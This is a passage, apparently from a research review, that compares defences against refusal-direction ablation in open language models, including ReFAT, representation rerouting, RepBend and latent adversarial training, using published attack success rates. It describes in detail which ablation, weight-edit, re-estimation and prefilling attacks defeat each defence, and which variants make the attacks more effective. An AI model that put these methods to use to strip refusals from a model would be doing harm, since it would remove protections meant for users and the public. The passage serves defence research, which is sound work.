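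The prompts used to estimate the directions are a less likely cause. The attacker's harmful prompts come partly from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so ReFAT trained against directions estimated from much the same kinds of prompts, which should have helped the defence, if anything.

### Training on supplied openings

ReFAT's loss trains the model to refuse from the first word of its reply, so the model gets no training in stopping after it has started to comply. In the samples Yu and colleagues print, their ReFAT model does recover from a friendly opening under ablation, but the benchmark's prefilling scores suggest that it doesn't recover when someone else has written the opening.

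Brugere and colleagues put a compliant opening before the refusal in ReFAT's training examples, drawing a new one each time from a pool of 86, and used different openings for the test. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut ReFAT's harm under prefilling from 0.532 to 0.199, still about twice the undefended model's 0.101.

If the other four harm scores stayed the same, the lower prefilling score would raise ReFAT's composite on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.292 to about 0.355, still well below 0.470. Brugere and colleagues don't report whether the added training changed those four scores. Even if prefilling is left out of the composite, ReFAT still scores below the undefended model on the same five models.

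### Whether better settings would help

Yu and colleagues have not released code for ReFAT, so Brugere and colleagues reimplemented it from the paper. They kept the published settings for the main parts of the method, including how often to remove the refusal directions, how often to recompute them, which layers to change and the learning rate. Yu and colleagues had tuned some of these settings on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, so they may not suit Phi-4.

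Brugere and colleagues trained about 100 ReFAT versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They varied how often and how strongly the training removed the refusal directions, the share of layers affected, the number of prompts used to estimate each direction, and the size of the LoRA matrices. The best version they report has a composite score of 0.398, up from 0.291 with the default settings. The undefended model scored 0.503 on the same test.

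The defaults lowered ReFAT's performance somewhat, but tuning these settings didn't bring it up to the undefended level. The search covered only one base model and left the training data and learning rate unchanged. It also ranked the versions by a score that takes less compute and put only the top three through the full test, which could miss the best one. That score is clearly a rough guide, since the three finalists for representation rerouting had composites of 0.476, 0.487 and 0.763.

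Brugere and colleagues also have a stake in the ranking, since their method, INSEP, comes first. They set INSEP's learning rate separately for different base models but used the same rate for ReFAT on all eight. INSEP also trains on supplied openings by design, which helps it on one of the five attacks. But all the main evidence on ReFAT comes from groups with a stake in the results. Yu and colleagues invented ReFAT, and the three groups that report serious failures were each proposing a competing method.

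### The evidence side by side

The table covers ReFAT and the DeepRefusal variant that uses ReFAT's recomputed directions. Percentages are attack success rates, and decimals are harm scores averaged over the eight models.

| Study | Model | Who trained it | Form of ablation | Judge | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Same group | Activations, one direction per layer, harmless average restored | Three classifiers | 53.3% | 10.4% |
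| Yu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Same group | As above | Three classifiers | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, recomputed variant | Same group | Activations, probably one direction throughout | Not named | 92.5% | 75.8% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Public checkpoint | Activations, one direction per layer, zeroed | Three classifiers | 85.1% | 4.4% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Public checkpoint | Re-estimation, worst of eight rounds | One classifier | – | 60% |
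| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Public checkpoint | Searched weight edit | Three classifiers | 88.7% | 85.3% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Same group | Activations, one direction per layer, zeroed | Three classifiers | 86.3% | 57.6% |
| Brugere and colleagues | Eight models | Same group | Standard weight edit, one direction throughout | One classifier | 0.455 | 0.643 |
| Brugere and colleagues | Eight models | Same group | Searched weight edit | One classifier | 0.820 | 0.704 |

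The choice of judge probably explains little of the disagreement, because each study scores its defended and undefended models in the same way.

### Why the results disagree

The form of the attack clearly affects whether it succeeds. On the public Llama-3-8B checkpoint, with the same judges, layer-by-layer ablation rarely succeeds, while the searched weight edit usually does. Both attacks were run on the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain the gap.

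Whether ReFAT withstands an attack may depend on whether the attacker removes a separate direction at each layer or one direction throughout the network. The choice between editing activations and editing weights can't in itself explain the results, because the two are equivalent when the attacker removes a single direction throughout the network. In both tests where ReFAT did very well on Llama-3-8B, the attacker removed a separate direction at each layer, as ReFAT does in training. The standard weight edit removes one direction throughout the network, and the attack that defeated the recomputed variant probably did too.

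Affine editing uses the harmless average and still produces more harm on the ReFAT models than on the undefended ones. This helps rule out another possible explanation for the difference in results, that Yu and colleagues' attack was weaker because it restored the harmless average.

The number of directions doesn't explain every result. Layer-by-layer ablation succeeded 57.6% of the time on Muhamed and colleagues' ReFAT version of Mistral-7B, so an attack can still succeed when it matches the training. Two groups also got different results when they trained Llama-3.2-1B with ReFAT. Merchan and colleagues found that ReFAT more than doubled the number of directions an attacker had to remove. In the benchmark, removing one direction gave a harm score of 0.637, above the undefended model's 0.452. The two groups used different training recipes, and Merchan and colleagues measured refusal while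 the benchmark measured harm.

Results also depend on how the model was trained, and the clearest evidence is from Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues both attacked it layer by layer and had nearly the same success rate on the undefended model. On their ReFAT versions, the first group's attack succeeded 21.1% of the time and the second's 57.6%. The two attacks differ in whether they restore the harmless average, but the second group's ReFAT model was no safer than the original even without an attack, so its training had clearly gone wrong. ReFAT seems hard to reproduce from its description, which may also explain some of the benchmark's poor results.

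Broken output explains part of the 4.4% on the public checkpoint, since that kind of ablation also ruined the model's ordinary answers. It can't explain the high harm scores in the benchmark, because gibberish gets a low harm score, so damage from the attacks would make ReFAT look safer than it is. Before the attacks, all eight ReFAT models also gave coherent, direct answers, scoring at least 0.975 on coherence and 0.972 on directness. Damaged output could distort the comparison only by making the undefended models look too safe, which may have happened on Phi-4 and Gemma-2-2B.

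There is much less evidence on recomputed directions. Xie and colleagues found that training with recomputed directions gave almost no protection, whereas training with one fixed direction worked very well. The benchmark's ReFAT models also recompute their directions and also fail when the attacker removes one direction throughout, so the earlier result is less likely to be specific to the variant Xie and colleagues tested. But ReFAT also recomputed its directions in its original tests and did well. Recomputing may therefore be harmful only in combination with something else, such as an attack that uses a single direction. The benchmark can't test this because it includes neither a fixed-direction version of ReFAT nor DeepRefusal.

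Two fairly simple experiments would settle much of the disagreement. The first is to apply the standard weight edit to the public Llama-3-8B checkpoint. If it succeeds, removing one well-chosen direction is enough, and the attacker doesn't need partial strength or an automated search. The second is to run the layer-by-layer test on the benchmark's ReFAT models. If they resist it, their training worked as Yu and colleagues intended, and the weight edits bypass it. If they don't, the training probably failed, and the benchmark is weaker evidence about the original method. Brugere and colleagues have not released their defended models, so anyone else will have to train new ones to run the second test.

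## Representation rerouting and whether it rests on a removable direction

ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing after an attacker deletes the refusal direction. Representation rerouting (RR) is meant to disrupt the model's internal processing if refusal fails and it starts a harmful answer, so that it can't finish. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed RR mainly against jailbreaks, as described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Because RR doesn't rely on refusal, deleting the refusal direction shouldn't affect it. In published tests, though, ablation's success rate against RR models ranges from 0% to 78%. Some of the high figures come from models that RR training had hardly changed. Others come from models where the training worked, and ablation seems to have disabled the rerouting along with the refusal.

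### The rerouting and retain losses

RR trains on two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The second, the retain set, contains text the model should keep processing as before: ordinary conversations, XSTest prompts and, for Llama-3-8B, extra refusal examples.

Llama-3-8B refuses most harmful requests, so a text that opens with one may activate refusal instead of the processing behind a harmful answer. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues deleted the request from some of the harmful examples and kept only the answer. The average success rate over six attacks was 2.5% with these answer-only examples and 5.8% without them.

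The training compares the activations of the original model, whose weights stay frozen, with those of the model being trained. On harmful text, the loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

and on the retain set it is

L_retain = ‖h_original − h_new‖

The rerouting loss falls as the new activation turns away from the original one, and it reaches zero when the two are perpendicular. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.96. If the new activation becomes (−4, 3), the similarity is zero and the loss has no further effect. The retain loss is the Euclidean distance between the two activations, so it penalises any change.

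The total loss shifts its weight from rerouting to retention as training goes on:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. For Llama-3-8B, α is 10 and T is 150. The two weights are therefore 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end.

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both the user's text and the reply, at layers 10 and 20 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B. They trained LoRA matrices in every layer up to layer 20, which took about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

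### Why a rerouted model produces broken text

Neither loss specifies what the model should write in place of a harmful answer. The rerouting loss only requires the activations to stop resembling the original ones, which they can do in thousands of dimensions. The layers after the twentieth then receive vectors unlike those they learned to process, so their predictions of the next word stop making sense. Under attack, a rerouted model often begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before giving any useful information.

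A different target could produce cleaner output. Zou and colleagues suggest steering harmful activations towards a refusal direction or the token that ends a reply. They left both ideas to future work but did test random targets on Llama-3-8B. Training failed to converge with one fixed random vector, and using a new random vector at each step gave an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

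The Llama-3-8B version should still refuse a plain harmful request in the normal way, because its retain set includes refusals. Leaving these refusals out lowered the average attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but also reduced the model's general ability.

The breakdown is visible in the model's activations. Zou and colleagues gave both versions of Llama-3-8B the opening of a harmful reply and found that their activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any text. The activations also grew much larger in norm, although neither loss requires this. In a similar test on Mistral-7B with a key word disguised, the change came only after the model had begun to write.

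Zou and colleagues found that RR does little harm on ordinary tasks. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench and from 78.6 to 78.5 on the math benchmark GSM8K, while its refusals of ordinary requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Xie and colleagues report a much larger drop on GSM8K, from 75.4 to 42.8, and attribute it to the nonsense output. However, their MMLU and GSM8K scores for the RR version of Llama-3-8B match those for Mistral-7B to the second decimal place, which is probably a copying error.

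### What the design predicts for ablation

Suppose a model uses one mechanism to detect harmful content and another to trigger refusal, and that RR depends on the first. If an attacker removes the refusal direction, the model stops refusing and starts to answer, but harmful content then appears in its activations and triggers rerouting, which makes the answer incoherent. Ablation should therefore have a low success rate, and many of the failures should be incoherent text.

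The prediction changes if the rerouting itself depends on a direction. Say that it begins when the component of the activation h along some unit vector w passes a threshold. After the attacker removes the refusal direction r, that component is

wᵀh′ = wᵀh − (wᵀr)(rᵀh)

If the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is h = (5, 5, 2), then h has a component of 7 along r. When the direction that triggers rerouting is w = (0, 0, 1), ablating r leaves the component of h along w at 2, because w is perpendicular to r. When w is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which partly overlaps with r, the ablation reduces that component from 4.6 to 2.08. If rerouting starts only above a threshold of 3, the ablation would prevent it in the second case, even though the attacker was targeting only refusal.

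Some overlap is likely, because the difference in means probably mixes harmfulness with refusal.

There is also evidence that a single direction can carry much of that signal. As an alternative to RR, Zou and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect harmful replies from the activations at each token, and stopped the reply once it was flagged. A linear classifier uses only an activation's component along one direction. On Llama-3-8B, this method reduced the average attack success rate over five settings from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 6.8% for a small nonlinear classifier and 3.1% for RR, all at about the same rate of over-refusal. An RR model could therefore use such a direction as its trigger, though the experiment doesn't show that it does. The classifier was also applied to activations from the reply, whereas an attacker normally estimates the refusal direction from activations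 at the end of the prompt.

The original paper doesn't test the prediction. Its closest experiment adds a fixed multiple of a refusal-related direction to ten middle layers. This attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 8.7% of the time on the version trained with representation rerouting. Unlike deleting a component, adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it may have little effect on the unusually long activations that rerouting produces.

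### The original model's direction and the defended model's own

Xie and colleagues included RR in their comparison with DeepRefusal and ablated RR using directions from both the original and the defended model. The figures are attack success rates in percent. The last two columns show results for prefilling, which bypasses refusal by starting the model's response with compliant text, without removing any direction.

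| Model | Ablation: undefended | Ablation: RR, original direction | Ablation: RR, own direction | Prefilling: undefended | Prefilling: RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 48.0 | 1.2 | 86.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 7.9 | 66.0 | 30.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 17.5 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.8 | 0.2 | – | 95.8 | 0.6 |

Deleting the refusal direction appears to interfere with the rerouting as well as the refusal. On Llama-3-8B, rerouting stops nearly every prefilling attack, but ablation with the original direction still succeeds 48.0% of the time. Both attacks get the model past its refusal, so rerouting would stop them about equally well if it depended only on the harmful content that follows. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B show similar gaps with their own directions, although prefilling was a weaker attack on those models to begin with.

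The scoring is unlikely to explain the gap, because RR should produce broken text under prefilling too, and the judge rarely counted those replies as harmful. A more serious objection is that the rerouting might fail on ablated activations simply because they are unlike anything in training, whereas prefilling resembles the harmful replies in the training data. The result shows that the rerouting can depend on what ablation removes, but the trigger needn't be a single direction.

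It is harder to explain why the original model's refusal direction works so much better on Llama-3-8B than the defended model's own, but the two training losses may be the reason. The retain loss keeps activations on refusals close to their original values, so the original direction should still work on the defended model. The rerouting loss moves activations on harmful text far from their original values. An activation that keeps its length but becomes perpendicular to its original position moves by about 1.4 times that length. If some of this movement already occurs at the end of a harmful prompt, it would dominate the difference in means, and the attacker would mostly measure the rerouting.

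For example, suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 5 units along the refusal direction and by 12 units along a perpendicular direction that rerouting created. The difference in means is (5, 12), and its unit vector is about (0.38, 0.92). Now suppose the attacker removes this vector throughout the network, including at an early layer where rerouting has not begun and the difference is (5, 0). The difference there becomes about (4.3, −1.8), so 85% of the refusal signal survives. An attacker who used the original refusal direction would have removed all of it.

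No one in these comparisons, including Xie and colleagues, has measured the angle between the two directions on an RR model, though this would be a simple check. The 1.2% could also mean that removing the model's own direction damages its output. Xie and colleagues report no quality scores under ablation, so their results don't rule this out.

The pattern is reversed on Llama-2-7B, but this probably has little to do with RR, because ordinary fine-tuning had the same effect on this model and success rates with RR are only about 8 and 15 points lower. On Gemma-7B, both directions work moderately well, but much less well than on the undefended model. The Mistral-7B figure is less informative because the transferred direction was nearly as ineffective after ordinary fine-tuning.

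### Repeated estimation on Llama-3-8B

Muhamed and colleagues attacked the released RR version of Llama-3-8B with directions estimated on the defended model. One round of ablation succeeded 1.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the six trained defences they compared. Xie and colleagues found a similar rate, 1.2%, for the model's own direction, although one group removed a separate direction at each layer and the other probably removed a single direction throughout the model.

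Muhamed and colleagues call the defence of Zou and colleagues "Circuit Breakers". They use "Representation Rerouting" for a different method, which maps harmful activations towards random targets by adding a small correction to the attention and MLP output matrices, without fine-tuning the model. Ablation with a re-estimated direction defeats this edit 86% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues explain that harmful and harmless activations remained linearly separable after the edit, so the attacker could still find a useful direction. The 86% isn't a result for Zou and colleagues' method, but the explanation is relevant to it because harmful activations that have been moved can still be distinguished from harmless ones that stay where they were.

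The released RR model held out for only one round of re-estimation. A single classifier, LlamaGuard-2, scored these attacks.

| Round | Attack success rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 32 | 7.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 32 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 75 | 7.11 |
| 4 | 72 | 7.09 |
| 5 | 69 | 6.53 |
| 6 | 66 | 6.49 |
| 7 | 63 | 6.29 |
| 8 | 65 | 5.90 |

By the third round the attack succeeds 75% of the time, and the model still scores 7.11 on MT-Bench. On the undefended model, an attacker can reach at most 73% while keeping MT-Bench above 7. At face value, RR's only protection is that the attack takes two more rounds, or about four minutes. ReFAT's later collapse was less useful to an attacker because the model's ordinary answers were much worse by then.

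The first row needs caution because the RR model scores 32% with no attack, compared with 2% for the undefended model. Its average over three classifiers for plain harmful requests is only 11.3%. If the two tests used similar prompts, the other two classifiers must have scored it at about 1% each, close to the 1.2% that Zou and colleagues found with a different classifier and manual checks. LlamaGuard-2 therefore seems to label some of the broken text as harmful. The same problem may explain why, in the three-classifier averages, the RR model looks worse than the undefended one against human-written jailbreaks (8.2% versus 2.9%) and AutoDAN (5.7% versus 0.4%).

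Some of the 75% may also be broken text. Probably not all of it is, because the rate rises from 0% to 75% over three rounds while the model's ordinary answers get better. But MT-Bench contains no harmful requests, so a good score doesn't show that the harmful answers were usable. Scores from the other two classifiers would help a lot.

Removing one direction per layer lowers the MT-Bench score from 7.73 to 5.40, but oddly, removing a second raises it to 7.19. Perhaps the first removal moves the activations on harmless prompts into a region that triggers rerouting, which degrades those answers too, and the second removes the trigger. If so, the trigger lies mostly within the few directions the attacker has deleted by then. Muhamed and colleagues don't examine this, but measuring how far the activations on harmless prompts move in each round would test it.

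The searched weight edit did much worse against RR than re-estimation did. Its best attempt succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model and 85.3% on ReFAT. The RR model's success rate with no attack is 11.3% under the same three classifiers, so the edit added only about 13 points.

The difference probably comes from the number of directions removed. The searched edit removes one direction from each matrix it changes, and the first round of re-estimation likewise removes only one at each point. The success rate rises only when a second and a third direction are removed. Brugere and colleagues also note that removing several directions at once has defeated RR where removing a single one did not. An attacker could edit the weights to remove several directions, so the 24.0% figure is better evidence about this particular edit than about weight edits in general.

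### RR on other model families

Muhamed and colleagues trained their own RR models for five other families and tested them only with standard ablation. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No attack: undefended | No attack: RR | Ablation: undefended | Ablation: RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 27.0 | 50.3 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.1 | 8.5 | 87.0 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 35.2 |
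| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 10.7 | 90.7 | 77.6 |

The defended Yi-1.5-9B answers 0.0% of harmful requests under ablation but 50.3% when it isn't attacked, nearly twice the undefended rate. Errors by one classifier can't account for the 50.3%, because the rate is an average of three classifiers and each contributes at most 33.3 points. The training seems to have made the model less safe. It is unclear why ablation brings the rate to zero. The attack may break the model's output, but there are no quality scores under attack for these model families.

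On Gemma-2-9B, RR barely changed the success rates with or without ablation, the MT-Bench score (8.35 before training and 8.42 after) or the share of XSTest prompts answered (80.4% and 79.2%). There was therefore essentially no rerouting for ablation to overcome. Qwen3-8B may be a similar case, since RR lowered its success rate by 13 points with ablation, but the rate did not fall without ablation.

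Muhamed and colleagues changed Zou and colleagues' original training method in ways that could affect the results. They used a different dataset and applied the rerouting loss to the last 30 to 50% of the layers, such as layers 19 to 31 in Mistral-7B, whereas Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. Starting later leaves fewer layers in which a disturbance can grow, and the model may already have computed most of its answer by then.

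Depth can't be the whole explanation, because RR fails on Gemma-2-9B and works well on GLM-4-9B even though the rerouted layers in both models come after the layers that matter for refusal. Muhamed and colleagues identified those refusal layers by ablating one layer at a time and recording how much refusal fell. These layers are between 12 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and between 16 and 22 in GLM-4-9B.

Longer training probably helped GLM-4-9B. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the length of training only when ablation still succeeded more than half the time. GLM-4-9B had one of these longer runs, which brought ablation's success rate down from above 50% to 6.5%. Under the same rule, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B would also have had longer runs, but without a comparable gain.

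### RR in the eight-model benchmark

In the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, RR's average composite score is 0.563, compared with 0.469 for the undefended models. RR ranks second among the seven defences, far behind the group's own method at 0.799.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from two models. RR raises the composite from 0.376 to 0.766 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.251 to 0.583 on Mistral-7B. On the other six models, the change ranges from a loss of 0.013 to a gain of 0.051.

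Qwen2.5-7B shows what happened on at least one of those six. The table gives harm scores, where lower is safer.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Undefended | RR, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight edit | 0.801 | 0.797 |
| Affine concept editing | 0.576 | 0.582 |
| Self-organising map | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| Searched weight edit | 0.847 | 0.909 |
| Prefilling | 0.101 | 0.098 |

Four of the five scores are within 0.006 of the undefended model's, and so are the scores for coherence, directness and knowledge. The searched edit does slightly better against RR, but its results vary between runs. With the default settings, the training evidently changed this model very little.

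Brugere and colleagues found better RR settings through a search. Of the three finalists, two had composites a little below the undefended model's, and the third reached 0.763. A composite of 0.763 requires an average harm score of at most 0.237, even if the model's answers were otherwise flawless, compared with the undefended model's average of 0.504 in the main comparison. RR seems to work either well or hardly at all on a given model, and settings tuned on one model may do nothing on another. A developer could detect a failed run with little compute by checking whether activations on harmful text had moved.

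On Mistral-7B the training clearly had an effect. The harm score averages 0.011 over the five attacks, so no single attack, including the one that removes several directions, can have scored above 0.055. But only 62.1% of the model's replies are coherent. If this measure includes replies to harmful requests, it penalizes RR for doing what its designers intended, and if it covers only benign requests, the defended model is barely usable. In either case the low harm score probably reflects a good deal of broken text, and it doesn't establish whether the trigger survived the attacks or the model produces broken text too readily.

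Results on Mistral-7B also depend heavily on the training recipe. Ablation succeeds 0.2% of the time in Xie and colleagues' test with a transferred direction, and 35.2% of the time against the version that Muhamed and colleagues trained. The second model's MT-Bench score barely changed, from 7.51 before training to 7.47 after. A gentler version of RR may preserve ordinary answers while blocking fewer harmful ones.

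The most encouraging result is on Llama-3.2-1B, where the strongest weight edit produces a harm score of 0.286 against RR and 0.832 against the undefended model. Like the other defences, RR gives almost no protection against fine-tuning on harmful data, which brings the harm score to 0.705, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model.

The 0.286 also depends on which token positions the attacker uses to estimate the direction. The benchmark's main attacks use activations only from the last token of the prompt, whereas Arditi and colleagues tried several token positions after the instruction and kept the best. This restriction could matter more for RR than for other defences. On Llama-3-8B, the original refusal direction worked far better than the one estimated on the defended model, so the usual estimate missed a more effective direction. If rerouting distorts activations more at some positions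 than at others, an attacker who searches several positions may find a direction closer to the original. That attacker needs very little extra computing and no access to the undefended model.

### RepBend, a related method

RepBend (representation bending) extends RR with further penalty terms. Muhamed and colleagues say these terms reshape the activations on harmful text along a learned direction while leaving benign activations unchanged. They tested the released Llama-3-8B version of RepBend alongside the RR version.

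RepBend resisted the searched weight edit better than any other trained defence, excluding one model whose output the edit had degraded. The edit succeeded on 1.3% of requests and standard ablation on 4.8%, while the edit succeeded on 24.0% for RR. RepBend answered 98.4% of the benign XSTest prompts, so it wasn't refusing indiscriminately. It lost some knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 68.1 to 64.4.

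Repeated estimation still worked, though more slowly than against RR. The success rate was 20% in the second round, 43% in the fifth and 58% in the seventh, when the model scored 6.62 on MT-Bench. The best success rate with an MT-Bench score above 7 was 43%, compared with 75% for RR. As with RR, the first round badly damaged the model's ordinary answers, lowering its MT-Bench score from 7.69 to 4.00, and the second restored them, raising the score to 8.29. Because this unusual pattern appears in two related defences, it is less likely to be an accident of scoring. The pattern also fits the idea that the first removal triggers the defence on harmless prompts and the second disables it.

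Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend resists the searched edit because its training ties refusal to many parameters. That may be right, but their results on other model families show that RepBend doesn't always provide this protection.

| Model | RepBend: no attack | RepBend: ablation | RR: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 5.5 | 65.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.0 | 13.3 | 6.5 |
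| Qwen3-8B | 0.3 | 24.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 81.0 | 35.2 |

RepBend does far better than RR on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B but far worse on Mistral-7B, where ablation succeeds 81.0% of the time, close to the 86.3% for the undefended model. The Mistral-7B model has the same MT-Bench and XSTest scores as the original and nearly the same MMLU score. RepBend training cut the share of harmful requests it answers without an attack from 40.6% to 18.9%. Whatever produced that improvement was evidently easy to remove, since one round of standard ablation undid it.

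## Latent adversarial training and the direction it leaves behind

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the change to a model's activations that most harms its behavior on each training example, as adversarial training on activations normally does. ReFAT skips this search and deletes the refusal direction instead. LAT never estimates a refusal direction, so it could in principle prepare a model for a much wider range of changes, including ablation. But removing a single direction still suppresses refusal in many LAT models, and several of the models that still refuse after the removal also refuse harmless requests.

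### How the search works

Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed LAT in 2024. Their method splits a network at some layer. The first part, f, turns a request x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an answer. The objective is

minimise over the weights: sum over examples of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the answer the model should give, L is a loss that rises as y becomes less likely, δ is a vector added to the activations, and ε limits its length. For a harmful request, y is a refusal.

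The algorithm uses gradients for both halves of the problem. It first moves δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss most. If δ is then longer than ε, the algorithm scales it down to length ε. With ε = 6, for example, a δ of (6, 8) has length 10 and shrinks to (3.6, 4.8). After several of these steps, the algorithm fixes δ and updates the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite it. In a later version by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, the algorithm searches for a δ that produces a particular harmful behaviour, whereas the original searches only for one that makes the right answer less likely.

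The search takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per training step, compared with 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass for ReFAT. Muhamed and colleagues needed about 15 hours on an A100 GPU for each LAT run and about 8 for ReFAT.

### What LAT did to Llama-2-7B

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the released chat model, one trained with perturbations to its token embeddings, and one trained with LAT, with perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4. For each version, they recorded the last token's activations at layer 14 of 32 on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless means as the refusal direction and zeroed it at every layer and token position.

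They also applied singular value decomposition to the activation differences between the paired prompts. This method finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the variation each one accounts for. If the singular values are σ_1, σ_2 and so on, component i accounts for a share of

σ_i² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

The table gives these shares in percent.

| Version | First component | Second component | Both |
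|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 54.2 |
| Embedding training | 43.8 | 4.8 | 48.6 |
| LAT | about 54 | about 20 | about 75 |

Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to disperse refusal, but they read these figures as showing a more concentrated encoding. It is more concentrated in the first two components together, but most of the increase is in the second. The first is now less than three times as large as the second, compared with ten times in the original. If the model relied on both components to refuse, removing one direction should have become less effective.

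It didn't. The next table shows how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests after ablation, in percent, so higher is safer.

| Model attacked | Original model's direction | Embedding-trained model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | – | 10.8 |
| Embedding training | 24.0 | 38.1 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 25.8 | – | 16.9 |

The LAT model refuses more often than the other two models under both the original model's direction and its own. But the LAT model's direction is the most damaging one for every model, and this outweighs LAT's extra robustness when an attacker estimates the direction on the LAT model itself. The LAT model refuses 16.9% of requests under its own direction, so the attack success rate could be as high as 83.1%, compared with at most 79.6% for the original model under its own direction. The true rates may be lower, since a response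 can avoid refusing and still be useless.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own direction. The evidence that the LAT model is more vulnerable than the original model is weak, because the gap of 3.5 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. The evidence that LAT yields a better attack direction is much stronger. Replacing the original model's direction with the LAT model's lowers the original model's refusal rate by 9.6 points, more than four standard errors.

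When each model's own estimated refusal direction is ablated, the model trained with embedding attacks has the highest refusal rate, at 38.1%. Ablating the LAT model's direction instead lowers that rate to 13.7%, so most of the advantage comes from a poor estimate of the embedding-trained model's own direction. Testing a defended model only with its own direction can therefore make it look robust when the direction was poorly estimated.

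### Why the direction might get stronger

Abbas and colleagues suggest that the perturbations expose the model to more of its activation space, so it learns a fuller representation of refusal. A simpler possibility is that LAT rewards a larger safety margin.

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along r is above 3, and harmful requests average 7. A perturbation of length 6 can lower the component to 1, and the model complies. Training can fix this by raising the average to 10, because the same perturbation then leaves the component at 4, still above the threshold. But ablation sets the component to zero whether it started at 7 or 10. The larger component also makes the difference in means a cleaner estimate of r, because incidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts are smaller in comparison. Enlarging the component doesn't help in the same way under ReFAT,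 which removes the signal along the estimated direction during training, however large it is.

The choice of layer may also have helped. The training perturbed only layer 4, so the model had ten layers in which to rebuild the refusal signal before layer 14, whereas ablation removes the signal at every layer. When Abbas and colleagues repeated the attack with directions from each layer, the layer 14 direction was still the most effective for all three models, so LAT had not moved refusal elsewhere.

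Comparing the length of the difference in means before and after LAT would easily test the margin explanation. Abbas and colleagues report only shares of variance, which don't show whether the signal grew. They also never ablated the second component, which may have little to do with refusal.

### Conflicting results on Llama-3-8B

Two groups attacked LAT versions of Llama-3-8B that others had released. The two ASR columns show the attack success rate as a percentage of harmful requests, and the last column shows the percentage of benign XSTest prompts that the LAT model answered before any attack.

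| Study | Attack | Undefended ASR | LAT ASR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Ablation, harmless average restored | 53.3 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Ablation, zeroed | 85.1 | 6.8 | 20.8 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Searched weight edit | 88.7 | 82.3 | 20.8 |

The groups may have used different checkpoints, but their results for one jailbreak, GCG, are close. It succeeded against LAT 9.1% of the time in Yu and colleagues' test and 8.0% in Muhamed and colleagues' test, compared with about 27% against the undefended model in both. In Yu and colleagues' test, LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG (9.1% versus 13.3%) but far worse against ablation. This fits the margin explanation, because a jailbreak prompt can only shift the activations so far, and a larger margin absorbs the shift.

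Differences in how XSTest was scored may explain some of the gap between 98.0% and 20.8%. Yu and colleagues measured compliance with the same three classifiers they used to judge harmful answers, which may miss some refusals of innocent questions. Muhamed and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort replies into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and counted only the full answers. If the classifiers did miss refusals, the 97.6% that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT is also too high.

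After the searched weight edit, the LAT model answered 82.3% of harmful requests, so the 6.8% doesn't show that its refusal could no longer be removed. The model had answered only a fifth of the benign prompts before the attack, so the edit evidently removed the excess caution along with the ordinary refusals. The edit also passed the check for large changes in the model's predictions on benign prompts. Layer-by-layer zeroing may have failed because it damaged the model, as it did with ReFAT, but Muhamed and colleagues did not measure the LAT model's answer quality under ablation or include the model in their re-estimation test.

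### Models that refuse nearly everything

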